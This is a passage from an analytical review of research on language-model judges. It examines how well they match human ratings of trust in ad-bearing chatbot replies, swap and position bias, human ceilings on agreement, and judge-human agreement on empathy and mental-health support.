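But a judge could reach a correlation above 0.84. Each half contains only half of the ratings, so its averages are noisier than those of the full set. The usual correction puts the reliability of the full set at (2 × 0.84) / (1 + 0.84), or 0.91. A judge whose scores matched the true averages would correlate with the full set at about the square root of that, 0.96. If the published 0.84 already includes the correction, that last figure is 0.92 instead. (The formulas are for ordinary correlations, so they are approximate here.) The judge therefore has more room to improve than the comparison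 of 0.73 with 0.84 suggests.

**Removed questionnaires.** The researchers dropped 27 of the 184 questionnaires because their ratings did not correlate positively with those of the other raters. They took this as a sign of carelessness, which it often may have been. But the filter misses about half of the people who guess, because their ratings correlate positively by luck. It is better at catching people who consistently disagree with the majority. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants mistook advertising links for references and thought the chatbot more credible because of them. Someone with that view could easily end up among the 27. Removing dissenters raises the agreement between the two halves, and probably the agreement with the judge.

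Hu and colleagues gave human raters the descriptions from the judge's prompts so that the two sets of ratings would be comparable. This is reasonable, but it means that raters on the trust metric were told to think about product mentions and hidden motives before they read any replies. The correlation therefore measures how similarly a model and a person apply the same rubric, whereas ordinary users read chatbot replies without one.

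The biggest problem is probably that the systems were unequal, because many of the Ad-Chat replies were bad. When asked what to see in Seattle, Ad-Chat named a few sights and then promoted Sydney, Australia, while Ad-LLM listed Seattle attractions. When asked about detox meals, Ad-Chat advertised a tea and supplement kit and described no meals, while Ad-LLM gave a sample menu for a day.

Suppose that people and the judge both rank all 20 Ad-LLM replies above all 20 Ad-Chat replies, and that within each group of 20 their rankings are random and unrelated. The expected rank correlation is then already 0.75:

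- The average rank is 10.5 in one group and 30.5 in the other, so the difference between the groups contributes a variance of 100.
- The total variance of the ranks from 1 to 40 is 133.25.
- 100 / 133.25 = 0.75.

So a judge could score about 0.73 just by recognising which system wrote a reply, without being able to tell a more trusted Ad-LLM reply from a less trusted one. This is an extreme case, because people's ratings of the two systems surely overlapped, and the real judge may well have picked up some finer differences. Separate correlations for each system would help show whether it did. Showing raters the replies side by side probably also exaggerated the contrast, while the judge's prompt contained only one reply at a time.

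Hu and colleagues report a single correlation of 0.73 across six metrics, and none for trust alone. The judge could match people closely on accuracy, miss them on trust, and still reach 0.73. The trust data would also be fairly thin. Dividing 3,140 ratings by 40 replies gives 78.5 per reply, although the paper reports an average of 65. If those ratings were spread evenly over the six metrics, each reply would have 11 to 13 ratings for trust. Forty replies is also a small sample for a correlation. If 0.73 was calculated over those 40, its 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.85.

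In the study, the judge and the raters broadly agreed about which replies were better. The study provides little evidence about whether they agree on trust in particular, or on which of two replies of similar quality is better.

### Same order, different levels

The four judges mostly agreed about which system earned more trust. The Ad-LLM version from the human study scored higher on trust than Ad-Chat in eleven of the twelve combinations of judge and question set. The exception was qwen-max on the ten humanities questions, where Ad-Chat scored 0.6 points higher.

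Trust scores also fall, as expected, when replies contain more ads. In the *GEM Bench poster*, Hu and colleagues raised the number of ads in each Ad-LLM reply from one to five, and the average trust score fell from 70.47 to 54.25. Accuracy also fell, from 80.32 to 67.80. Extra ads may well make a reply less relevant, which the accuracy metric covers, but a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

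The effect of Ad-LLM's final rewriting step is less reassuring. The step makes the promotion blend in better but doesn't make the reply less commercial. On the travel, recipe and software questions, it raised kimi-k2's trust score from 40 to 49, and qwen-max's and claude-3.5-haiku's scores by about 2 points. People might also trust the rewritten reply more, in which case the judges would be predicting trust correctly, even though the reply deserves no more of it.

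Where the judges disagreed was on how much trust the replies earned. The table gives the average trust scores for Ad-Chat.

| Judge | Humanities questions | Travel, recipes, software | Shopping searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 61.80 | 55.47 | 22.66 |
| qwen-max | 53.40 | 44.18 | 28.22 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 52.80 | 36.09 | 5.00 |
| kimi-k2 | 49.80 | 30.52 | 0.90 |

On the shopping searches, the same system averages 28.22 from one judge and 0.90 from another, kimi-k2. The lowest score above zero is 30, so kimi-k2 must have given zero to at least 97% of the replies. The highest possible score is 90, so gpt-4.1-mini, with an average of 22.66, must have scored at least a quarter of them above zero.

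Hu and colleagues also changed the model that wrote the replies, keeping gpt-4.1-mini as the judge. Across five writing models, Ad-Chat's trust score on the shopping searches ranged from 22 to 45. Changing the writing model moved the score by 22 points, compared with 27 points for changing the judge.

Percentage improvements are even less stable. On the shopping searches, Ad-LLM's trust score was over 60% higher than Ad-Chat's with gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, 31% higher with qwen-max, 502% higher with claude-3.5-haiku, and 1,376% higher with kimi-k2. The kimi-k2 figure is so large mainly because that judge gave Ad-Chat a score of just 0.90. The gap in points was about 12 with kimi-k2, smaller than the 25 with claude-3.5-haiku.

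None of this contradicts a high rank correlation, which ignores levels.

### Why a fixed threshold doesn't work

Suppose a company will launch a shopping assistant only if its average trust score is at least 20. The decision then depends on which model the company uses as the judge. Ad-Chat passes with gpt-4.1-mini or qwen-max but fails with claude-3.5-haiku. With kimi-k2, even Ad-LLM, the better system, fails with a score of 13, which is lower than the score gpt-4.1-mini gives Ad-Chat.

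A single threshold adjustment for each judge wouldn't be enough to correct for differences in strictness, because which judge is stricter can depend on the kind of question. On the travel, recipe and software questions, qwen-max scored Ad-Chat 11 points lower than gpt-4.1-mini did, but on the shopping searches it scored Ad-Chat almost 6 points higher. An adjustment that aligned these two judges on one kind of question would push them further apart on the other.

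Running the judge repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent tendency to score high or low either. The nine runs by Hu and colleagues reduce only the random variation in kimi-k2's average score.

The human study can't show which judge scores shopping replies at the right level, since only five of its 20 questions came from the shopping set and the paper doesn't report trust results for them separately. Until someone collects human trust ratings for shopping replies, it is safer to use such a judge to compare two systems on the same questions, with the same judge and prompt. If the company later replaces the judge model, it needs to score both systems again, because the old and new scores aren't on the same scale.

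## Comparing two replies that differ only in where the advertisement sits

Hu and colleagues compared two systems whose replies were often very different. A company that has already chosen its chatbot faces smaller decisions, such as whether to put a meal-kit ad before or after the last step of a recipe. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on this kind of decision and concluded that the judges "are not reliable substitutes for human evaluation". That is probably right for the judges they tested, but the accuracy scores the paper reports first are the weakest evidence for it.

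### One reply, one ad, four positions

The benchmark uses 258 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and ads that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier dataset. Software matched each conversation with a relevant ad, and human reviewers removed unsuitable material. The median ad is 25 words long, and the median reply is 194.

Each ad appears in four positions, one per version of the reply: before the text (front), at two points inside it (early and late), and after it (end). The early and late positions are the two gaps between sentences where a formula predicts the ad will disrupt the text least, so "late" means only the later of the two and may be far from the end. Each version comes both with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored.

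Four positions make six pairs, so there are 1,548 pairs in each form. For each pair, a reader answered six questions with "Version A", "Version B" or "Tie":

1. Which version reads more smoothly?
2. In which version is the ad easier to notice?
3. Which version better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the reply?
4. If you had to click on one of the ads, which would it be?
5. Which version feels more trustworthy and less manipulative?
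6. Which version do you prefer overall?

That gives 18,576 answers (1,548 × 6 × 2), one for each question about each pair. Only the fifth question, called the trust question below, bears on trust and felt manipulation.

The two versions in a pair also differ slightly in wording, because a small language model, Qwen3-8B, rewrote the ad to fit each position. In one example, where a user asks about the Booking app, the ad at the end describes Expedia as "another travel partner to consider", while the ad after the first sentence mentions "deals across many destinations". Some readers may therefore have chosen a version for the ad's wording rather than its position.

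The readers also knew that every reply contained an ad. As an attention check, they had to identify the version that showed the ad earlier and submit the ad's text. The judges' prompt also mentions the ad and includes an instruction to pay close attention to it. The results therefore apply to ads that the reader has noticed, not to cases like the cook who skims past the TansyBox sentence.

### What readers preferred

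Ai and colleagues summarise the answers with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning paired choices into scores. Each position gets a score, the four scores add up to 1, and a position's chance of winning depends on its score relative to its opponent's. The version used here also allows for ties and for a habit of favouring whichever reply comes first:

P(first reply wins) = a·d / (a·d + b + t·√(a·b·d))

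Here a and b are the scores of the ad positions in the replies shown first and second, d is the advantage of being shown first (1 means none), and t is how readily the rater declares a tie. Suppose late scores 0.4, front scores 0.1, d is 1 and t is 0.5. Late then wins 67% of the time, front wins 17%, and the rest are ties. If raters had no preference among the four positions, each would score 0.25.

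These are the readers' placement scores on three of the questions:

| Question and form | Front | Early | Late | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, unlabelled | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.374 | 0.279 |
| Trust, labelled | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.432 |
| Overall preference, unlabelled | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Overall preference, labelled | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Ease of noticing, unlabelled | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.136 |
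| Ease of noticing, labelled | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

Readers trusted the reply most when an unlabelled ad came late in the reply and when a labelled ad came at the very end. Both preferences were moderate. For unlabelled ads, readers chose the reply with the late ad over the one with the ad at the end 57% of the time. For labelled ads, they chose the reply with the ad at the end 66% of the time. These percentages are inferred from the scores and exclude ties.

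Unlabelled ads were also hardest to notice in the late position. Readers gave these late ads the highest ratings for being trustworthy and "less manipulative", even though they had just had to find them.

The labelled end position is the closest of the eight arrangements to ChatGPT's, although the benchmark's ad is still a line of the reply.

The scores can't show whether labelling an ad makes people trust a reply more, because they add up to 1 within each form and no reader compared a labelled version with an unlabelled one.

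Ai and colleagues report that the placement scores are very stable, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.95 on every question. But they split the conversations, not the readers, so the same people could contribute to both halves. The result suggests that these readers would give similar answers about other conversations, but it doesn't show that other readers would agree with them.

It is also unclear how many readers there were. The paper says the researchers recruited 12 students and researchers from universities in the United States, Canada and China, but a table lists 32 annotators for the labelled form and 30 for the unlabelled form, with a median of about 49 comparisons each. The table fits the total better, since 1,548 / 32 is about 48. Perhaps 12 people completed several batches each and the table counts batches. If so, the answers treated as correct are based on the preferences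 of 12 students and researchers.

### How often the judges matched the readers

The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Several of their developers have since released newer models, which may perform differently. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the judge chose the same answer as the reader, out of three options. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for labelled ads and the second for unlabelled ads.

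| Judge | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Accuracy, trust question (%) | Swap error, trust question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 / 50.3 | 49.9 / 54.5 | 18.0 / 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 / 49.9 | 48.6 / 52.8 | 27.1 / 32.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 / 49.9 | 47.2 / 52.3 | 14.2 / 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 / 48.7 | 47.7 / 50.6 | 25.3 / 27.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.4 / 48.8 | 47.4 / 51.4 | 32.2 / 42.2 |
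| Grok 4.1 | 46.3 / 47.5 | 49.4 / 50.8 | 23.5 / 30.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5 / 48.1 | 45.8 / 50.3 | 35.6 / 42.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.0 / 46.2 | 47.5 / 49.7 | 38.2 / 44.8 |

Random guessing would score 33%. The accuracy the paper reports for each answer implies that readers called a tie in about 20% of the labelled test cases and 17% of the unlabelled ones, and split the rest evenly between A and B. A judge that always answered "A" would therefore score about 40%, and the language-model judges score only 4 to 10 points above that. When the reader chose A or B, GPT-5.4 made the same choice about 60% of the time.

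The judges agreed with one another more often than with the readers. On the trust question, two judges gave the same answer 71% of the time for labelled ads (average Cohen's kappa 0.45) and 68% of the time for unlabelled ones (0.40). They agreed much less on which ad they would click, with a kappa of about 0.14.

Pooling the judges hardly changed the result. A majority vote of all eight scored 47.9% on labelled ads, slightly below the best single judge, and 50.4% on unlabelled ads, 0.1 points above the best single judge. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, so it does little to correct preferences they share.

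### The best score anyone could get

An accuracy of 50% may be better than it sounds, because readers disagree and the benchmark records only one reader's answer to each question about each pair. Suppose that, for some pair, half of all readers would choose A, a quarter would choose B and a quarter would call it a tie. The best prediction is A, but it matches a randomly chosen reader only half the time, so no judge can average more than 50% on such pairs.

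This limit is the human ceiling. In general, it is the share of people who give the most common answer to each item, averaged over all items (Inoshita, 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*). If people split 50/25/25 on half the pairs and 80/10/10 on the other half, the ceiling is 65%.

Two readers can agree with each other less often than a judge agrees with them. When readers split 50/25/25, two chosen at random give the same answer 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), while a judge that always predicted A, the most common answer, would match a reader 50% of the time.

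Ai and colleagues report no human ceiling and say that their split-half figures are not one. With only one answer per question and pair, the ceiling can't be calculated directly. A few more answers might not be enough. Inoshita studied texts that people had labelled for emotion, with an average of 3.4 labels per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from about 61% to 74% depending on the statistical method, so the choice of method could determine whether a classifier looked nearly perfect or had plenty of room to improve.

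Ties probably limit how much agreement is possible. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of chatbot answers, and five of them served as the human reference. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The answers came from different models, so their differences were probably easier to see than a change in the position of one sentence.

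A small extra study could give a usable estimate of the ceiling for advertising. Thirty readers would each answer the trust question about 100 pairs of replies, giving 3,000 answers, about a sixth of the number Ai and colleagues collected.

### Training a small model on the readers' choices

The benchmark does give a lower bound on the best score a judge could achieve. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than most of the judges, on readers' answers to questions on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the reader's answer more probable and the two other answers less probable. They also added copies of the comparisons with the order of the replies reversed.

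Training raised the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 50.5% on labelled ads and from 36.5% to 55.8% on unlabelled ads. Most of the gain came in the first two of five passes through the data. The trained model beat the best judge by only 2.4 points on labelled ads and 5.4 on unlabelled ones. The judges therefore missed something, and the highest achievable accuracy is at least about that far above the best judge's.

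Even the 2.4-point gap is a bit doubtful. A fifth of the conversations should supply about 1,870 labelled test cases, but the paper reports 3,714. The test set probably contains each comparison in both orders. If so, the cases aren't independent, and the paper's significance tests, which assume they are, overstate how certain the gap is.

On the trust question alone, the trained model beat GPT-5.4, the best of the other judges, by 2.5 points for labelled ads and 2.7 for unlabelled ads. With about 650 test cases for each kind of ad, the margin of error is more than 4 points, so the trained model may be no better than GPT-5.4 at judging trust.

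The trained model's improvement on unlabelled ads came from recognising ties. It recognised 53% of the readers' ties, while GPT-5.4 recognised 3%. That difference adds about 8 points of accuracy, more than the whole 5.4-point gap between the models. When readers chose one reply, GPT-5.4 matched them slightly more often (60% against 56%), partly because it hardly ever answered "Tie". A model can learn from examples how small a difference these readers would call a tie, but it would struggle to guess this from a prompt.

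A rule that ignores the conversation and always picks the position readers trust more on average might do nearly as well as the trained model. Judging by the placement scores, this rule would match about 65% of the decided answers on the trust question for unlabelled ads and 62% for labelled ads. If ties are as common on this question as on the others, its accuracy would be roughly 54% and 50%. The judges scored 50–55% and 46–50%, and the trained model scored 57% and 52%. So there is little sign that the judges or the trained model can tell in which conversations readers would depart from their usual preference. Readers may not depart from it in any predictable way.

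### When the replies change places

Swap error is better evidence against the judges because measuring it requires no human answers. Suppose Version A is the recipe with the TansyBox sentence in the middle, Version B is the recipe with the sentence at the end, and the judge picks B. After the swap, the same reply is Version A, so the judge should pick A. If it picks B again or calls a tie, the verdict counts as an error. If the judge calls a tie the first time, it should also call a tie after the swap.

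On the trust question, the eight judges' average swap error was 27% for labelled ads and 33% for unlabelled ads. Ai and colleagues stress that even the most stable judges reverse about a quarter of their decisions, but that figure averages all six questions, and the click question raises it with a swap error above 40%. Kimi K3's swap error on trust was lower, at 14% for labelled ads and 22% for unlabelled ads.

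Similar rates occur outside advertising. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller models on general answer pairs and found inconsistency rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen-3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

Swap error also limits accuracy, because when a judge gives incompatible verdicts on the same pair, at most one can be correct. With a swap error of 33%, accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 83.5%, even if every reader agreed. The judges scored far below that, so order effects explain only part of the shortfall. The rest must come from reader disagreement and from verdicts that were consistent but wrong.

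Some judges clearly favoured one position over the other. On overall preference, six of the eight favoured the reply shown second, unlike the 2023 judges, which mostly favoured the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first reply in 37% of its decided verdicts on labelled ads and 35% on unlabelled ads. Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first.

GPT-5.4 had almost no lean, choosing the first reply 49% of the time, but its verdicts on overall preference failed the swap test in 13% of labelled and 23% of unlabelled comparisons. Its errors went in both directions and cancelled out, so studies that measure only the lean can miss many inconsistent verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured only the lean for 21 judges on general questions, and found 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models generally had smaller leans.

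Human readers might be inconsistent too. Those in *LLMAdBench* chose the first reply 51% of the time, so they didn't strongly favor either position, but neither did GPT-5.4. Nobody showed the same readers the same pairs in reverse order, so there is no human swap error to compare with the judges'.

When a judge's verdict on a pair is unstable, an evaluator shouldn't assume that readers are also split on it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested a related idea by comparing the spread of a judge's possible verdicts with the spread of human ones. On the questions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the correlation was weak at best.

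Zheng and colleagues suggested two remedies in 2023. The evaluator can run both orders and count a win only if the judge prefers the same reply both times, with any other result counted as a tie. Or the evaluator can randomise the order and rely on a large number of comparisons to average out the bias. An evaluator should use one of these, because both stop the order from systematically favouring one ad position. But the first would turn at least a quarter of the average judge's trust verdicts on these ads into ties, and neither can correct a preference that appears in both orders.

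### The judges' preference for the end

On overall preference, seven of the eight judges scored the end position highest, whether or not the ad was labelled. Mistral Large 3 instead scored the late position highest for unlabelled ads, as readers did. The paper gives no separate trust scores for the judges, but their answers on trust and overall preference favoured the same version at least 94% of the time, so they probably preferred the end position on trust as well.

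Ai and colleagues also point to how extreme the judges' scores are. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 0.85 for labelled ads, where readers gave it 0.36. Extreme scores don't necessarily mean that a judge predicts readers badly. If two thirds of readers prefer the end to some other position and a judge has to give one answer, its best choice is the end every time. A judge that predicted the majority perfectly would therefore get a placement score close to 1 for the readers' favourite position, while the readers' own score would be lower because they disagree with one another.

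The judges therefore got the most important point right for labelled ads but not for unlabelled ones, where readers put late first (0.352, 95% interval 0.317 to 0.389) and end second (0.281, 0.252 to 0.313). The difference is small, and a judge that chooses end over late loses little accuracy because readers themselves are split about 56 to 44. But the error is consistent across conversations, so a larger sample won't remove it. A company that wanted to please readers and relied on seven of these judges would put its unlabelled ads in the wrong place.

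The judges may be applying a general rule that promotion belongs after the answer, whether or not the ad has a label. That rule could even be better for users, because an unlabelled ad is easier to notice at the very end than late in the text. It would make the judges more useful for advising on fair advertising, but it wouldn't help them measure what readers feel.

### Would a better prompt help?

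Each judge received a single prompt with all six questions and instructions not to write a step-by-step analysis and to keep each reason under 15 words. Judges had to give each choice before its reason, so the written reason couldn't influence the choice. They were also instructed to answer "Tie" when uncertain, but they chose it in less than 10% of cases on the trust question.

Reasoning helps some judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that Qwen 3 models averaged 84.5 on a multilingual test with a reasoning step and 75.6 without one. The benefit seems smaller for stronger models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that larger judges are more accurate without reasoning, so they have less to gain from it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of images and text, also found limited gains for larger models and warned that extra reasoning might amplify their biases.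 In that study, reasoning helped more with checkable problems than with open-ended writing, and a trust question about an ad's position is closer to open-ended writing.

On that evidence, a prompt that allowed reasoning would probably raise these judges' scores a little. Ai and colleagues could check this with a small test that repeats only the trust question, with the two replies in both orders, and has the judge give its reason before its choice. Until then, the results apply only to quick verdicts with this prompt.

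### Whether the fifth question measures trust

A more basic problem is that the trust question is nearly interchangeable with the questions about overall preference and smooth reading. When readers picked a side on both trust and overall preference, the two answers matched 97% of the time for unlabelled ads and 94% for labelled ones. The placement scores for trust and smooth reading never differ by more than 0.03.

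A halo effect could explain this, because readers answered all the questions about a pair on one page. But the same result could also arise without a halo, because when two replies differ only in the position and wording of an ad, the version that seems less pushy is also likely to read better and be preferred. Readers did distinguish between some of the questions. Their overall favourite was the version with the more noticeable ad only about 30% of the time, and the version whose ad they would rather click 75% to 79% of the time.

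The question also combines two qualities, trustworthiness and lack of manipulation, and under its instructions the ad should be suitable, transparent and not overly pushy. An ad at the top of a reply is arguably both more transparent and more pushy than one in the fifth paragraph. A reader who thinks so has to decide which matters more, and nobody can tell from the answer how they decided.

So a judge that predicted the fifth answer perfectly might only be predicting which version reads better. To isolate trust, a benchmark would need pairs in which trust and readability conflict, such as a clumsy but clearly labelled ad against a smooth unlabelled one. *LLMAdBench* has all the material for that comparison but never pairs a labelled version with an unlabelled one.

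### Why GEM-Bench's judge looked better

Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between a judge and people, which seems hard to reconcile with judges that barely reach 50%. Their judge was gpt-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.4, so a better judge doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies measure agreement differently. Hu and colleagues compared the judge with averages over dozens of ratings, whereas Ai and colleagues compared it with one reader at a time. If 60% of readers prefer one reply, a judge that picks it agrees with the average but with only 60% of individual readers.

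The *LLMAdBench* judges look much better when scored in a similar way to GEM-Bench. For unlabelled ads, readers ranked the positions late, end, early, front, from most to least preferred overall. Mistral Large 3 matched this order exactly, and the other seven judges ranked them end, late, early, front, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8 with readers. These correlations are only illustrative because they compare just four positions. The judges did less well on labelled ads. All eight put the end first, as readers did, but four of them put the front second, whereas readers put it last.

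The differences between replies are also smaller in *LLMAdBench*. Both replies give the same answer and carry the same ad, and they differ only in where the ad sits, whereas a judge could do well on GEM-Bench just by telling good replies from bad ones.

Research on other material supports this explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites earlier work showing that order bias is greatest when two replies are close in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages of known relevance to a search query. Swapping the order of the passages reversed the models' preference in 24% to 45% of cases, and did so more often when the passages were closer in relevance. The models rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders.

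There is some sign of the same pattern within *LLMAdBench*. Readers found unlabelled ads far easier to notice at the front of a reply than anywhere else, and the judges were 52% to 65% accurate on that question. Readers' preferences were much weaker on which version better preserved the reply's usefulness, and there the judges were 32% to 39% accurate.

Both results can therefore be true. A company could probably use a judge of this kind to catch the Megabus reply before it reached users, and could also use it to flag an unlabelled ad at the front of a reply. It can't yet use the judge to find out whether the cook would trust the recipe more with the TansyBox sentence before the last step or after it.

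## How judges compare with people on empathy, warmth and satisfaction

The judges in *LLMAdBench* may have done badly because small changes to an ad are hard to judge, or because any question about feelings is hard to answer from text. Studies of empathy, emotional support and satisfaction help separate these explanations, because they compare judges with people on questions about feelings without any advertising. In several of these studies, judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The results depend heavily on which people the researchers asked.

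### A question with a checkable answer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used a judge for a much more concrete question. They trained five language models to write more warmly and tested whether this weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether each reply started to answer the request or showed willingness to. Two of the authors judged 235 replies in the same way. GPT-4o agreed with each author 91.9% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.82 and 0.80), and the authors agreed with each other 98.3% of the time (kappa 0.96).

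In a second check, GPT-4o graded factual answers and was given the correct answer in its prompt. On another 235 replies, it agreed with one author 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 95.7% of the time.

These kappas are higher than nearly all of those for felt qualities, but the judge was still clearly worse than a second person. On the harmful requests, it disagreed with each author about 19 times, while the authors disagreed with each other four times. On questions about feelings, judges often come closer to matching human agreement, largely because people agree with each other less on those questions.

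Ibrahim and colleagues measured the warmth of replies with a formula instead of a judge. The formula compares the probability that GPT-2, an old language model, assigns to a reply's text after phrases like "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases like "The stranger said". This measures whether the wording resembles that of close relationships, but a user might still find that wording cloying.

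### What a supporter does and what the other person feels

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison on empathy. It uses 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four collections. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers (paid online raters) and three language-model judges answered a total of 21 questions about the conversations. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly.

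The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. Median agreement across the questions was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the judge and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its results table supports 0.33. The judge was closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were on 18 of the 21 questions.

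The medians hide large differences between questions, as these six show:

| Question | Two experts | Judge and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the other person to elaborate? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the supporter give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would the reply make the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Would the reply make the person feel accepted? | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
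| Did the replies show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The first two questions concern things a rater can point to in the text, such as a follow-up question or a suggestion. To answer the others, the rater has to infer what someone meant or how someone else would feel. Kumar and colleagues found that experts, too, generally agreed more on observable behaviour.

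Other studies show a similar pattern. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a judge and human raters scored chatbot conversations from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement with the user, both of which are fairly visible in a transcript. The judge's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at least as strongly as the raters' scores did with one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared average human and judge ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. The correlation ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference, a pattern the paper calls a "concreteness gradient".

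But concreteness doesn't explain all the differences in agreement. In the same paper, agreement was slightly lower on verbosity than on guardedness, although verbosity is more concrete. In the empathy study, the judge's agreement with the experts on whether replies were relevant and on-topic was only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for crowdworkers. Agreement was rather good on several questions about how a reply would make someone feel, but the experts' answers to those questions overlapped so much that they may have been giving the same overall judgment each time.

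The result on dismissed emotions is the most worrying for measuring felt manipulation, because polite wording can hide both dismissal and manipulation. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker thought the same line validated the person's emotions. If few conversations contained dismissal, that would lower everyone's kappa, but the experts still reached 0.49 with each other.

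### Whether a judge can beat an expert

It is tempting to read 0.60 against 0.58 as a narrow win for the judge. But the judge's figure is for agreement with three experts' combined rating, so a fairer comparison is with a hypothetical fourth expert. If two experts agree at r, another equally good expert should agree with the average of n experts at about

r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.58 and n = 3, that gives 0.68, so the judge was probably somewhat worse than another expert would have been. (This treats kappa as a correlation, so it is only approximate.)

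Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, warn against the same misreading in their own results. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The ratings covered soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's account of who or what was to blame. The judges were Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, and about three lay readers also rated each reply. The table gives weighted kappas, and the third-expert column is estimated from the formula.

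| | Two experts | Third expert and their average (estimate) | Qwen3.8-Max and their average | Claude Sonnet 5 and their average | Lay average and their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The judges did better than the lay readers on soothing, reframing and endorsement. They did worse than the estimate for a third expert on soothing and reframing, but seem to do better on endorsement, the hardest of the three for the experts. However, the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. At the top of that range, a third expert would reach about 0.71 and do better than the judges.

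### Ranking chatbots and scoring single replies

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model judges rate informational qualities better than emotional ones. Three people with psychiatric training rated ten replies, nine of them by chatbots, to each of 1,000 mental-health messages. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each chatbot's scores and used two versions of the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the judges and the people. One version measures agreement on the order of the chatbots, and the other also takes the level of the scores into account. The ranges below cover the four judges.

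| Quality | Agreement on order | Agreement on order and level | Judge's average minus clinicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

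The judges ranked the chatbots on empathy nearly as well as on guidance, but they overstated the replies' empathy by more than half a point. The ranking scores are also imprecise because there were only nine chatbots. GPT-4o scored 0.84 for ranking them on empathy, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

Relevance and safety don't fit a simple split between information and emotion. The safety result is probably due partly to the clinicians giving every chatbot an average between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little to rank. Close scores can't fully explain the relevance result, because the chatbots' scores for understanding were about equally close and three of the four judges ranked them well on it. Results elsewhere in healthcare vary just as much. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median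 of 0.69. GPT-4o reached 0.48 on subjective aspects of safety in counselling replies.

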